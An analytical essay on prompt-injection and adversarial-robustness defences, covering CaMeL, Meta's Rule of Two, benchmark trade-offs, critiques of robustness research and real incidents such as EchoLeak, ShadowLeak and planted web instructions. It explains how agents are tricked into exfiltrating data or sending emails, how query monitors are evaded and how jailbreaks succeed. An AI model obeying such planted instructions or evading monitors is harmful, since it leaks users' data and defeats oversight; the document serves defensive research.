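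David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its high privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix this flaw in classical programs, but he doubts that they can fix it in a language model. Designers should therefore assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model could gain direct access to every tool it can call. If a system can't tolerate that risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

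OpenAI has made a similar admission about Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams, calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and says that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". OpenAI had trained a language model to attack the browser agent, rewarding it for attacks that worked. In one attack, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter.

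OpenAI responded partly by training the agent against the new attacks, but it also limits what the agent can do. The agent asks for confirmation before some consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email. Users can also choose a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without access to their accounts, so a web page that fools it still can't make it move money from their bank. Fortune (2025) described this mode the week Atlas launched, along with a "Watch Mode" meant to keep users in control on sensitive sites.

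### One component among many

Security engineers rarely depend on a single component being perfect, but Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, complain that research on adversarial attacks does. They found that all 31 defences against evasion in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, either filter out adversarial inputs or improve the model's performance on them. Researchers judge such defences against an attacker who has unlimited access to an isolated model, even though the operator of a real system could notice the attacker and respond.

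As one example, Eykholt and colleagues examine a published attack on a system that flags improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows everything about the detection model. They ask how the attacker would get that knowledge, since IT staff would normally run the detector, and how she would hide her many queries to it. A hospital that allowed both would have a bigger security problem than a vulnerable model.

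They also tested how easily a defender could notice an attack in progress. They used the Square attack, a black-box method that queries the model repeatedly to find a damaging change. Against two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, it eventually succeeded on all 100 images they tried. They then added Blacklight, a detector that compares each query with the previous 50 and raises an alarm if two are too similar. With Blacklight running, the attacker could fool the ordinary classifier before setting off the alarm for 24 of the 100 images, and the adversarially trained one for 13. Blacklight raised no false alarms on three sets of normal inputs, the largest containing 117,577 photographs of landmarks.

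So the two defences worked better together, although an attacker can get around the monitoring. Eykholt and colleagues found that she almost always succeeds if she puts enough harmless queries between her attack queries. She has to guess how many she needs, and the extra queries take time and money. She could also use harmless queries to train a stand-in model and attack that in private. Monitoring mostly slows attackers down and gives the defender time to react. For language models, David C recommends logging tool calls, because an attacker who is still refining an attack may cause some calls to fail.

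### Limiting what a fooled model can do

David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails you can't search your inbox, so a model reading that email shouldn't be able to either.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three capabilities: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Under the rule, an agent may have no more than two of these in one session unless a person supervises it or the developer has another reliable check. An email assistant with all three could read a spam message, follow its instructions and forward the inbox to the spammer. The developer can prevent this by letting the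 assistant read only messages from trusted senders, keeping private data away from it, or having a person approve messages to unfamiliar recipients.

Each option makes the assistant less useful. If it reads only messages from trusted senders, it can't answer a new customer. Requiring a person's approval keeps all its abilities, but Meta warns that people may approve things blindly. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a careful user could miss private data that an attacker has tricked the assistant into encoding in invisible characters.

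Beurer-Kellner and colleagues want to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. They describe six designs that work towards this by giving up some of the agent's flexibility.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get the model to pick the wrong action from the list, if the attacker can influence the request |
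| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools | Change the text that the reading model returns |
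| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the untrusted data | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its final answer | Plant instructions in the results that remain |

Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. In a map-reduce design, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file might be wrongly counted as an invoice, but its author could have achieved that anyway by writing a convincing invoice. The file can't make the agent open other files or send them elsewhere. The design doesn't help if the task requires reading several files together, because each model sees only one.

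### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute designs with a record of where each piece of data came from. David C calls the paper one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design.

Imagine that a user asks, "Send the March invoice to the accountant Dana mentioned in her last email." A planning model reads this request, which is trusted, and writes a short program. In simplified form, it might look like this:

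```
email = last_email_from("Dana")
address = reader("Find the accountant's address", email)
invoice = open_file("March invoice")
send_email(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

The planning model hasn't seen Dana's email, so nothing in the email can influence the program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and labels each value it handles with where the value came from and who may see it.

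1. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it as coming from Dana.
2. It gives the email to a second model, the reader, which has no tools. The reader returns an address, and the interpreter labels that address as coming from Dana's email. The planning model refers to the address only by its name in the program.
3. The interpreter opens the invoice and labels it as private to the user.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. Suppose the policy says that private files may go only to addresses that the user has typed or saved. This address came from an email, so the interpreter refuses to send the invoice, or asks the user first if the developer has set it up that way.

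Suppose that Dana's email includes text from an attacker. If the text is an instruction to forward the whole inbox, nothing happens, because only the reader processes the text and the program has no line that forwards the inbox. But if the text causes the reader to return the attacker's address, the program reaches its last line with the wrong address, and only the policy check prevents the invoice from going to the attacker. The interpreter can't distinguish the attacker's address from the accountant's. It has a record that the address came from an email, so it stops in both cases and interrupts the user even when there is no attack.

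The labels must also follow the data through everything the program does. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a program's choice between two actions can reveal something about a secret even if the program never copies it. CaMeL also restarts failed programs from code that its interpreter doesn't track. Garby and colleagues built a programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that its labels follow every such influence, except what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. The proof holds however the language model behaves, but it requires developers to label their data sources correctly.

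### How much usefulness the limits cost

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents simulated tasks and plants attacks in the data they read. The banking set has 16 tasks with nine attacks each, and the team ran everything three times. They also tested Randori, an agent written in their own language.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks in completed runs |
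| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

The policy checks roughly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. With only 16 tasks, every CaMeL figure has a margin of error of more than 20 points either way, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The planner and reader stay separate even with the checks off, so these figures don't show how CaMeL compares with an undefended agent.

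That separation alone stopped more than 99% of the attacks. About two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack required an action that would never appear in the program for the user's task. The policy checks stopped only a handful of attacks and prevented about 15 of 48 tasks from being completed. But AgentDojo probably understates the checks' value, because its attacks predate CaMeL and weren't designed to beat it. An attacker who knew the design would target the values inside the program, such as the accountant's address, which the separation doesn't protect.

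Other systems of this kind also lose usefulness. TypeGuard enforces similar policies by different means, and its developers tested it on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. It completed 15 of 21 tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. Garby and colleagues quote the developers' explanation that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

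Randori recovers some of the loss by letting the planning model make exceptions. Before reading any outside data, the planner can allow a specific untrusted value in a specific action. With a third model, Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 of 48 tasks with these exceptions and 30 without them. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited an exception. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from can't distinguish that attack from the user's request, because the user asked the agent to trust the file.

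How much flexibility an agent loses to these defenses depends heavily on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email assistant would lose little by committing to a plan, since the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what an email says. A browser agent often has to read a page before deciding what to do next, so a fixed plan suits it badly. That may be why OpenAI relies so much on training and confirmations for Atlas. Some designers accept weaker protection in return for flexibility. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a more permissive version of information tracking that lets an agent work with untrusted data and blocks only specific dangerous uses of it.

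An agent that stores data between requests needs further protection, because text planted during one request might affect a later one. *SPA* (2026) presents a system that keeps labels on saved data across requests and makes the planner finish its whole program before any tool runs. Tests on an extended version of AgentDojo again showed a trade-off between security and usefulness.

### Who writes the policies

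Somebody has to decide what each tool may do with each kind of data. Rules that are too strict keep stopping the agent, and rules that are too loose let attacks through. Some rules are also hard to express in code. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that tries to renew an expiring document-signing subscription so that it can continue its work. A rule that checks only the vendor and the amount might allow the renewal, even though nobody gave the agent authority to sign a contract. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for any new commitment.

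The survey also describes having another language model write a policy for each request, which reduces the work. If that model reads only the user's request, an attacker can't reach it through planted text, but the model can still write a bad policy by mistake.

Developers can also start with the coarse permissions that many organisations already use. In another of OpenAI's examples, a coding agent may propose a fix but can't merge it into the main code. Text planted in the code instructs the agent to install unapproved software and turn off a security test. The code repository's rules should block both changes even if the text misleads the agent. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the damage doesn't reach the finished product. The example comes from guidance rather than a test of a deployed system, but it relies on controls that programmers already understand.

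Those controls can also have bugs. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The software started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but it didn't check that the click was real. Another browser extension could fake a click and make the assistant read the user's email. If the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking, this happened silently. Making the model more robust wouldn't have helped, because the flaw was in the software around it. But this is an ordinary bug, and programmers know how to make software check where a click came from, while they have no comparable fix for a model that mistakes quoted text for an instruction.

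### Limits on actions don't make answers true

A harder objection is that an attacker may only need the system to give an answer. A shop's assistant that can search the company's documents, but has no other tools and no access to private data, easily satisfies Meta's rule. If somebody plants a passage in those documents with the wrong deadline for returning a kettle, the assistant can still give that deadline to customers.

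Supporters of these limits mostly concede that an attacker can still corrupt what an agent writes. Meta says its rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response, which it counts among the "lower consequence" results of prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say a planted calendar entry can change the contents of an email that sends the user's schedule to a boss, even if the assistant committed to its plan in advance. CaMeL can label a sentence as coming from an outside page, but the label doesn't indicate whether the sentence is true.

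A wrong deadline for returning a kettle does less harm than a stolen inbox, and a customer can check it. But some systems only give answers, and a wrong answer can do serious harm. If a nurse acts on a chatbot's false reply about a dose, the harm happens without any tool call. Map-reduce can help a little here, because a separate model reads each document and ordinary code can combine the results so that no single document determines the answer. That works only if the system retrieves more accurate documents than false ones.

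## The case that robustness research is poorly aimed or cannot measure its progress

Some of the sharpest critics of robustness research work in the field. One group argues that researchers spent years defending image classifiers against a kind of attacker that rarely exists in practice. Another argues that the attackers studied in language-model research are realistic enough, but that nobody can reliably tell whether a defence against them works.

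### Who needs an invisible change?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers would have to keep their changes too small to notice. The team included Ian Goodfellow, who had helped introduce the fast gradient sign method four years earlier. They sorted attackers by what they could submit to a system, then looked for a real product that each kind would have reason to attack.

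| What the attacker may submit | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Anything at all | A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |
| Anything that carries the attacker's content | A spammer with an advert, or a malware author whose program must still run |
| Anything that looks normal to a person | Someone in disguise, trying to get past both a camera and a guard |
| A given item, changed in any way that preserves its content | A pirate streaming a boxing match past a copyright detector |
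| A given item, changed so slightly that nobody can tell | No compelling example found |

Most defences for image classifiers assumed conditions close to those in the bottom row. In the standard test, the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change each pixel only slightly. But the pirate can crop the picture or add a thick border, because viewers who want to see the fight will tolerate the changes. The spammer writes a message from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to.

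Papers on these defences sometimes mentioned real threats, but Gilmer and colleagues found an easier attack for most of them. For example, researchers often warned that someone could subtly alter a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. An attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car already has to cope with missing ones. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras could buy a spray meant to overexpose photographs of the number plate, which would defeat a human reviewer as well as a classifier.

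Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks that ignore the limit. Nobody had broken Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier within its limit of 0.3 per pixel. Gilmer and colleagues left each digit alone and changed the background without restriction. People could still read the digits, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which required no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle. The classifier made a mistake after a median of six tries.

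In the simplest attack, the attacker submits unaltered images and hopes the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on such images. Against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, this attack would succeed more than twice as often after adversarial training as before it.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors here, arguing that for security the number of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and carry them over to other models. The fast gradient sign method nearly always finds errors that random sampling would almost never hit. His point seems right for attackers who need one particular input to get through. Someone banned from a building can't use a stranger's photograph that the camera happens to misidentify, because she has to get her own face past it.

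### Cheaper ways past a detector

Industry practitioners made the same complaint at a seminar in July 2022, telling academics that "real attackers guess". Several participants then wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which uses three case studies to argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics and that companies have therefore given adversarial defences low priority.

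A security company shared data from a phishing detector it was using. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 web pages, which human experts had to check. Apruzzese and colleagues found that most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. They looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that phishers have used for decades. Eykholt and colleagues list blurring, cropping and misspelling among these tricks.

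This evidence may omit phishing pages built with gradient attacks. The company gave the experts pages that the detector was unsure about, but a good gradient attack, like that of Biggio and colleagues, makes a detector confidently wrong.

Another case study describes the four layers of Facebook's spam detection. The first layers block bulk activity, often without machine learning, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Because the verdict combines several layers and isn't immediate, a spammer may not know which action triggered it. That makes it hard to run an attack that depends on thousands of quick answers from one model.

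The third is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Researchers usually count queries to measure how much effort an attack takes, which would favor the winner's attack, but a criminal might prefer the one that took less time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences. Only three gave any cost in money, and none measured the cost of people's time.

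The attackers assumed in academic papers also tend to know more than real ones would. In a hospital example that Eykholt and colleagues criticise, even an attacker with partial knowledge must know roughly 30% of a week's access log, or 24,700 entries. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor working all seven days would see about 140 entries. They complain that reviewers accept attacks that rely on such assumptions while expecting defences to be almost perfect. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more common.

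They admit that they can't prove the claim in their title. They found no recorded incident that involved gradients, but a malicious file doesn't include a record of how its author made it. The argument is still influential in network security. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) uses it to argue against resource-intensive defences for intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't normally query or inspect.

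Attackers can also run much the same search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes, keeps the best one and repeats. Gradients make this search more efficient, but the weakness is in the model either way. So the case studies are better evidence about which attacks are easy today than about which models are safe. OpenAI's automated attacker for its Atlas browser suggests that software might make clever attacks easier, in which case criminals could start using them without understanding the methods behind them.

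### Why progress is harder to measure with language models

Research on language models mostly avoids the fault that Gilmer and colleagues identified, because it lets the attacker write any prompt. But Rando and colleagues argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Robustness is hard to measure partly because "harmful" has no formal definition. Anyone can check whether a classifier labeled a cat as a dog, but a non-expert can't easily tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds that some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, even though some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A model can therefore look less robust only because its developer made a different choice. Prompt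 injection is easier to measure, since a tester can check whether the agent carried out the injected instruction, such as sending an email.

The lack of any limit on the prompt also removes a useful check. With images, a tester can lift the limit of 8/255, and the attack should then always succeed. If it fails, something is wrong with the test. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't work for language models, because even attackers who can write anything often need a lot of manual work to succeed.

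Automated search works badly on text. A common method looks for a string of characters that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help, which is only a rough stand-in for a harmful answer. Gradients are also a poor guide when the input is text, and Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random. When they wrote, human experts still found better attacks than automated search did. Schwinn and colleagues cite work in which putting a request in the past tense got past most leading models of the time, a weakness that automated attacks hadn't revealed. A defence may therefore survive an automated attack only because the attack was weak.

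Testers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Some of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, and an attacker may be able to fool them too. Rando and colleagues also warn about defences that resemble the judge. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and the judge flags 80 of them. If the developer uses a copy of the judge as a filter, it will block those 80 and let the other 20 through. The judge will miss the same 20, so the test will record no successful attacks.

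Finally, companies change their models without saying so. In 2023 Zou and colleagues showed that attacks built on open models also worked on the largest commercial ones. Some of those models later resisted the same attacks, but as Schwinn and colleagues note, outsiders can't tell whether the companies made the models more robust or just added a filter. And no one can repeat an old experiment once the company has withdrawn that version of the model.

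### Who will re-test the defences?

In image classification, other researchers caught many of the mistakes by breaking more than 50 published defences, often after the original developers had reported good results. Schwinn and colleagues doubt that this will happen on the same scale with language models. The smallest models in the usual benchmarks have over 7 billion parameters, about 22 times as many as the largest network in Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 scaling study. Each defence may also need an attack tailored to it by hand. Many researchers will lack the money to do this, or any incentive to spend months checking someone else's work.

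That prediction was perhaps too pessimistic, because researchers have since attacked twelve defences in a single study. But the incentives remain, because a developer gets a publication for a new defence whether or not anyone tests it again.

### Average-case and worst-case security

Rando and colleagues record several replies to their own argument. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real ones. Researchers could have studied jailbreaks of a fixed length, for instance, but chose to study attackers without such limits. This reply answers Gilmer and colleagues better than it answers Rando and colleagues, because researchers can work on a real problem and still be unable to measure their progress.

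Another reply is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may generally be true, but they distinguish average-case from worst-case security. If 200 of 1,000 test prompts jailbroke an old model and only two jailbroke its successor, the average would have improved a hundredfold. But if either of those two prompts worked reliably, an attacker who found it could reuse it and post it online for others. Rando and colleagues think developers have improved the average case while barely improving the worst case.

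How much this matters depends on the attacker and the harm. If most attackers give up when an attack becomes expensive, as Apruzzese and colleagues believe, then better average-case security prevents a lot of ordinary fraud and abuse. But average-case security is much less reassuring if one successful attack could help somebody build a biological weapon.

A third reply is that developers can surround the model with enough safeguards to make failures rare. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users, but they worry that outsiders can't properly test a complicated system whose parts are secret. They note that keeping researchers out has led to serious breaches elsewhere in computing. Schwinn and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about filters. Attackers beat most image filters, which had to spot tiny changes to pixels, but chatbot filters can check the meaning of the request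 and the answer, and early results have been strong.

### Real vulnerabilities and well-defined problems

Rando and colleagues want researchers to state in each paper whether they are studying a real vulnerability or a scientific problem, so that reviewers can judge it accordingly. A paper on a real vulnerability can be valuable without a precise measure of harm, as long as the danger is clear and immediate. Researchers aiming for scientific understanding should choose a problem narrow enough to state formally and test rigorously.

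Schwinn and colleagues suggest examples of such narrow problems. One is to test only whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Another is to train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a particular hidden input. The tester knows that a successful attack exists because she put it there, so an automated search that doesn't find it has failed. This restores some of the check that researchers lost when they moved from images to text. The tester also doesn't need a judge, because she can measure how likely the model is to reveal the key. Schwinn and colleagues also ask companies to keep fixed versions of their models available to researchers for a guaranteed period.

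Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge the danger that researchers could train methods to do well on hidden keys without protecting against other threats. Small changes to pixels were also supposed to be a convenient test problem. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors had hoped in 2014 that solutions to it would carry over to other kinds of attack. Instead, the best methods trained directly on the test's measure, and the protection didn't seem to extend to other threats.

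As a partial safeguard for images, Gilmer and colleagues suggested collecting several kinds of change that preserve an image's content, such as altered backgrounds or added lines, and keeping some of them out of training. A defence that handles only the kinds it trained on would then do badly on the others. Testers of language models could similarly keep whole styles of attack out of training, although an attacker may still invent one the testers didn't think of.

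## Do attackers use these weaknesses outside the laboratory?

Apruzzese and colleagues based their 2022 claim that real attackers don't compute gradients mostly on evidence from phishing and spam. Since then, companies have connected language models to people's email and to the open web, so newer incidents are a better test of the claim. Reports of these incidents mix three kinds of evidence. When researchers break a live product, they show that a weakness exists. Attack material found in the wild, such as an instruction hidden in a web page, shows that someone attempted an attack or meant it as a joke. An attack with an identified victim shows that an attempt worked and hurt someone. Many of the reports also come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. These companies may be right, but they have a reason to present their findings as alarming.

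### Demonstrations on live products

The best-documented demonstration is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a person's work emails and files. The security company Aim Security built a working version in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, and the employee doesn't have to click on anything. When she later asks Copilot about her work, it retrieves the email along with internal documents. The instructions make Copilot put confidential data into a web address in its answer, and her software automatically contacts that address, which delivers the data to the attacker.

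The attack crossed two security boundaries. A stranger's email entered the same prompt as the company's private documents, and nothing reliably stopped the email's author from directing what Copilot did with them. Copilot's answer, meant only for the employee, then triggered a request to an outside server. Microsoft had guarded the first boundary with a classifier for planted instructions and the second with restrictions on links and outside content, but Aim's researchers got past all of these defenses.

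The second failure matters for Meta's rule that an agent should have no more than two of three risky capabilities. Copilot read untrusted email and had access to private data. It could also communicate with outsiders just by displaying an answer, which a designer could easily have missed because Copilot couldn't send email.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. These scores estimate how much damage an attack could do, and Microsoft reported no known exploitation of customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It targeted a real product, but they don't describe a real victim.

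"No known exploitation" is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, as a related demonstration called ShadowLeak shows. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. A planted email could make the agent find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker. Because the agent ran on the provider's servers, the outgoing request might never appear in the records of the user's browser or her employer's security software, and the provider might have been the only party able to detect an attack. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August, with no evidence of a campaign against the public.

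Demonstrations have become more frequent. Constantin counted four research teams that broke AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One of them, the security company Manifold Security, found the fake-click flaw in Claude for Chrome. The flaw exposed email, documents and calendars, and Manifold rated it high severity, or critical if the user had let the assistant act without asking. The victim must first install a malicious browser extension, which is a real obstacle, though people do install them.

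The July research also included memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants something that an assistant stores and uses in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) describes a one-click method, a link that opens the assistant with the attacker's prompt already filled in. But four demonstrations in ten days mainly show that many researchers are looking for these flaws, so they are little evidence of how many criminals are using them.

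### Instructions planted on the open web

In April 2026 Forcepoint, which sells security software, reported ten instructions planted on live websites. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes one that directs an agent with payment access to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another that directs it to a donation page. A third is meant to make a coding assistant delete what looks like a folder of backups. Among the less serious ones, one calls for a poem about corn instead of an answer, and another calls for a summary that repeats the word "cows" throughout and recommends hiring the site's owner. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* calls several of the ten fairly innocuous.

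Even a page with a hidden request for a secret API key, a password that one program uses to access another, may have been part of a game rather than a real attack. The same hidden text mentions a "flag", which is what hacking contests call the hidden answer to a puzzle.

Sewani argues that the PayPal instruction is too specific to be a test, since it gives the exact amount and every step. The details show what its author wanted an agent to do, but a prankster could have written them too. Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but he documents no payments, deleted files or stolen keys.

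Google looked for similar instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Its researchers searched for known phrases, used Google's Gemini model to classify the results, and then checked them by hand. Most of the instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or efforts to guide or deter AI systems. One was meant to trap AI visitors on a page that never finishes loading. A small number were meant to steal data, but the example Google gave was a website author's experiment. The researchers found little sign of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

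Google's researchers found 32% more malicious instructions in the February 2026 archive than in the one from November 2025. The increase is hard to interpret without the underlying counts, because a rise from 25 to 33 would also be 32%. Google expects such attacks to grow in scale and sophistication. It sells both AI assistants and security services, so it has reasons both to reassure people and to warn them.

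The fullest numbers come from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), by a mostly academic team. The team searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl for 3,963 variants of known phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 285 hosts (a host is roughly a website), or about one host in 87,000. They also searched two indexes of internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts. Some instructions appear in more than one row of the table.

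| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

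The typical "attacker" here is a website owner who doesn't want AI systems reading the site. Site operators planted about 80% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample, while less than 2% came from visitors' comments. The most common template is just a request for random numbers. Of the 13 attempts to steal data, nine were for the developer's hidden instructions and four were for other secrets.

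Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials on 13 models to test whether the instructions worked. Smaller models that received a page as plain text followed the instructions up to 8% of the time. When the page kept its original structure, so that a model could tell hidden comments from the main text, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are low, but an agent may read thousands of pages, and even 0.2% is too high for a request to send money.

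All of these searches can miss subtle attacks. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions simply order the model to drop its current task, but they found most of them by searching for phrases that give that order. Aim's researchers worded the EchoLeak email like an ordinary business request, so a search for suspicious phrases would probably miss it. It would also have arrived in a private inbox, which no public archive covers. The searches therefore show that crude attempts exist and that most aren't criminal, but not that subtle attempts are rare. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks, which suggests that they may come to account for a larger share of attempts.

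### Fake support numbers in chatbot answers

The clearest evidence of criminal use is a campaign that applies corpus poisoning to the open web and uses no hidden instructions. In September 2026, researchers at the security company Vigilance Security described the campaign, which they call Dark Sourcery. Scammers post false customer-support details for well-known companies across the web, hoping that a chatbot or an AI search summary will find a planted phone number and present it as the real one.

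The targets include Delta, Lufthansa, Chase, Citi and Airbnb. The Israeli business newspaper Globes reports that thousands of new posts appear every day on government and university websites and on social media. IlSoftware.it reports that scammers also use reviews, PDFs and fake support pages. This variety helps them because a number that appears on a university site, in a forum and in a review seems to be confirmed by three independent sources. Taking down one post has little effect, partly because archived copies can still reach the AI systems.

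Someone who calls a planted number reaches a call centre that offers help with a flight or a bank account. The scammers may then charge far more than the official fee, or ask for card details. Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, a Serbian press account, reports that the researchers called some of the numbers and people answered with offers of this kind. This is stronger evidence than a hidden instruction on a web page, because scammers answered the calls and were ready to take money.

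The size of the harm is still unknown. Kurir says nobody knows how many people fell for the scam. Vigilance counted at least 374 brands that the scammers impersonated, but this figure doesn't measure how many customers lost money. IlSoftware.it notes that the figure comes from Vigilance's own research and isn't an independent census. It also passes on reports that people had payment data stolen after calling numbers they got from AI systems, but it doesn't identify any victims.

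Vigilance's researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI, and by their account neither company treated the findings as a security flaw. Google replied that misleading AI-generated information was "out of scope" for the programme that pays outsiders who find vulnerabilities. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Some of the impersonated companies also declined to act, because nobody had broken into their systems.

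Google's reply is easier to defend. A programme that rewards bug reports needs limits, and we can't tell from those limits what Google does about planted numbers elsewhere. OpenAI's reply applies a standard from ordinary software to a system that behaves differently. Suppose a chatbot gives a scammer's number in 2% of its answers. A tester who asks ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it, but if 50,000 customers ask, about 1,000 of them will get the scammer's number. A better test would ask the same question several hundred times and report the rate.

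It is also unclear how much of this fraud is new. Gizmodo described an earlier report on the same technique by Aurascape, which also sells security, and noted that con artists had been planting fake numbers in Google Search for years. In *Dial F for Fraud*, Graphika found scam numbers in searches for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App support, where scammers were targeting people who wanted to report an earlier fraud. Other scammers don't use search engines or chatbots. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Scammers pose as airline customer support to help with your complaints*, describes fraudsters who look for people complaining about airlines on social media and then pose as the airline's staff.

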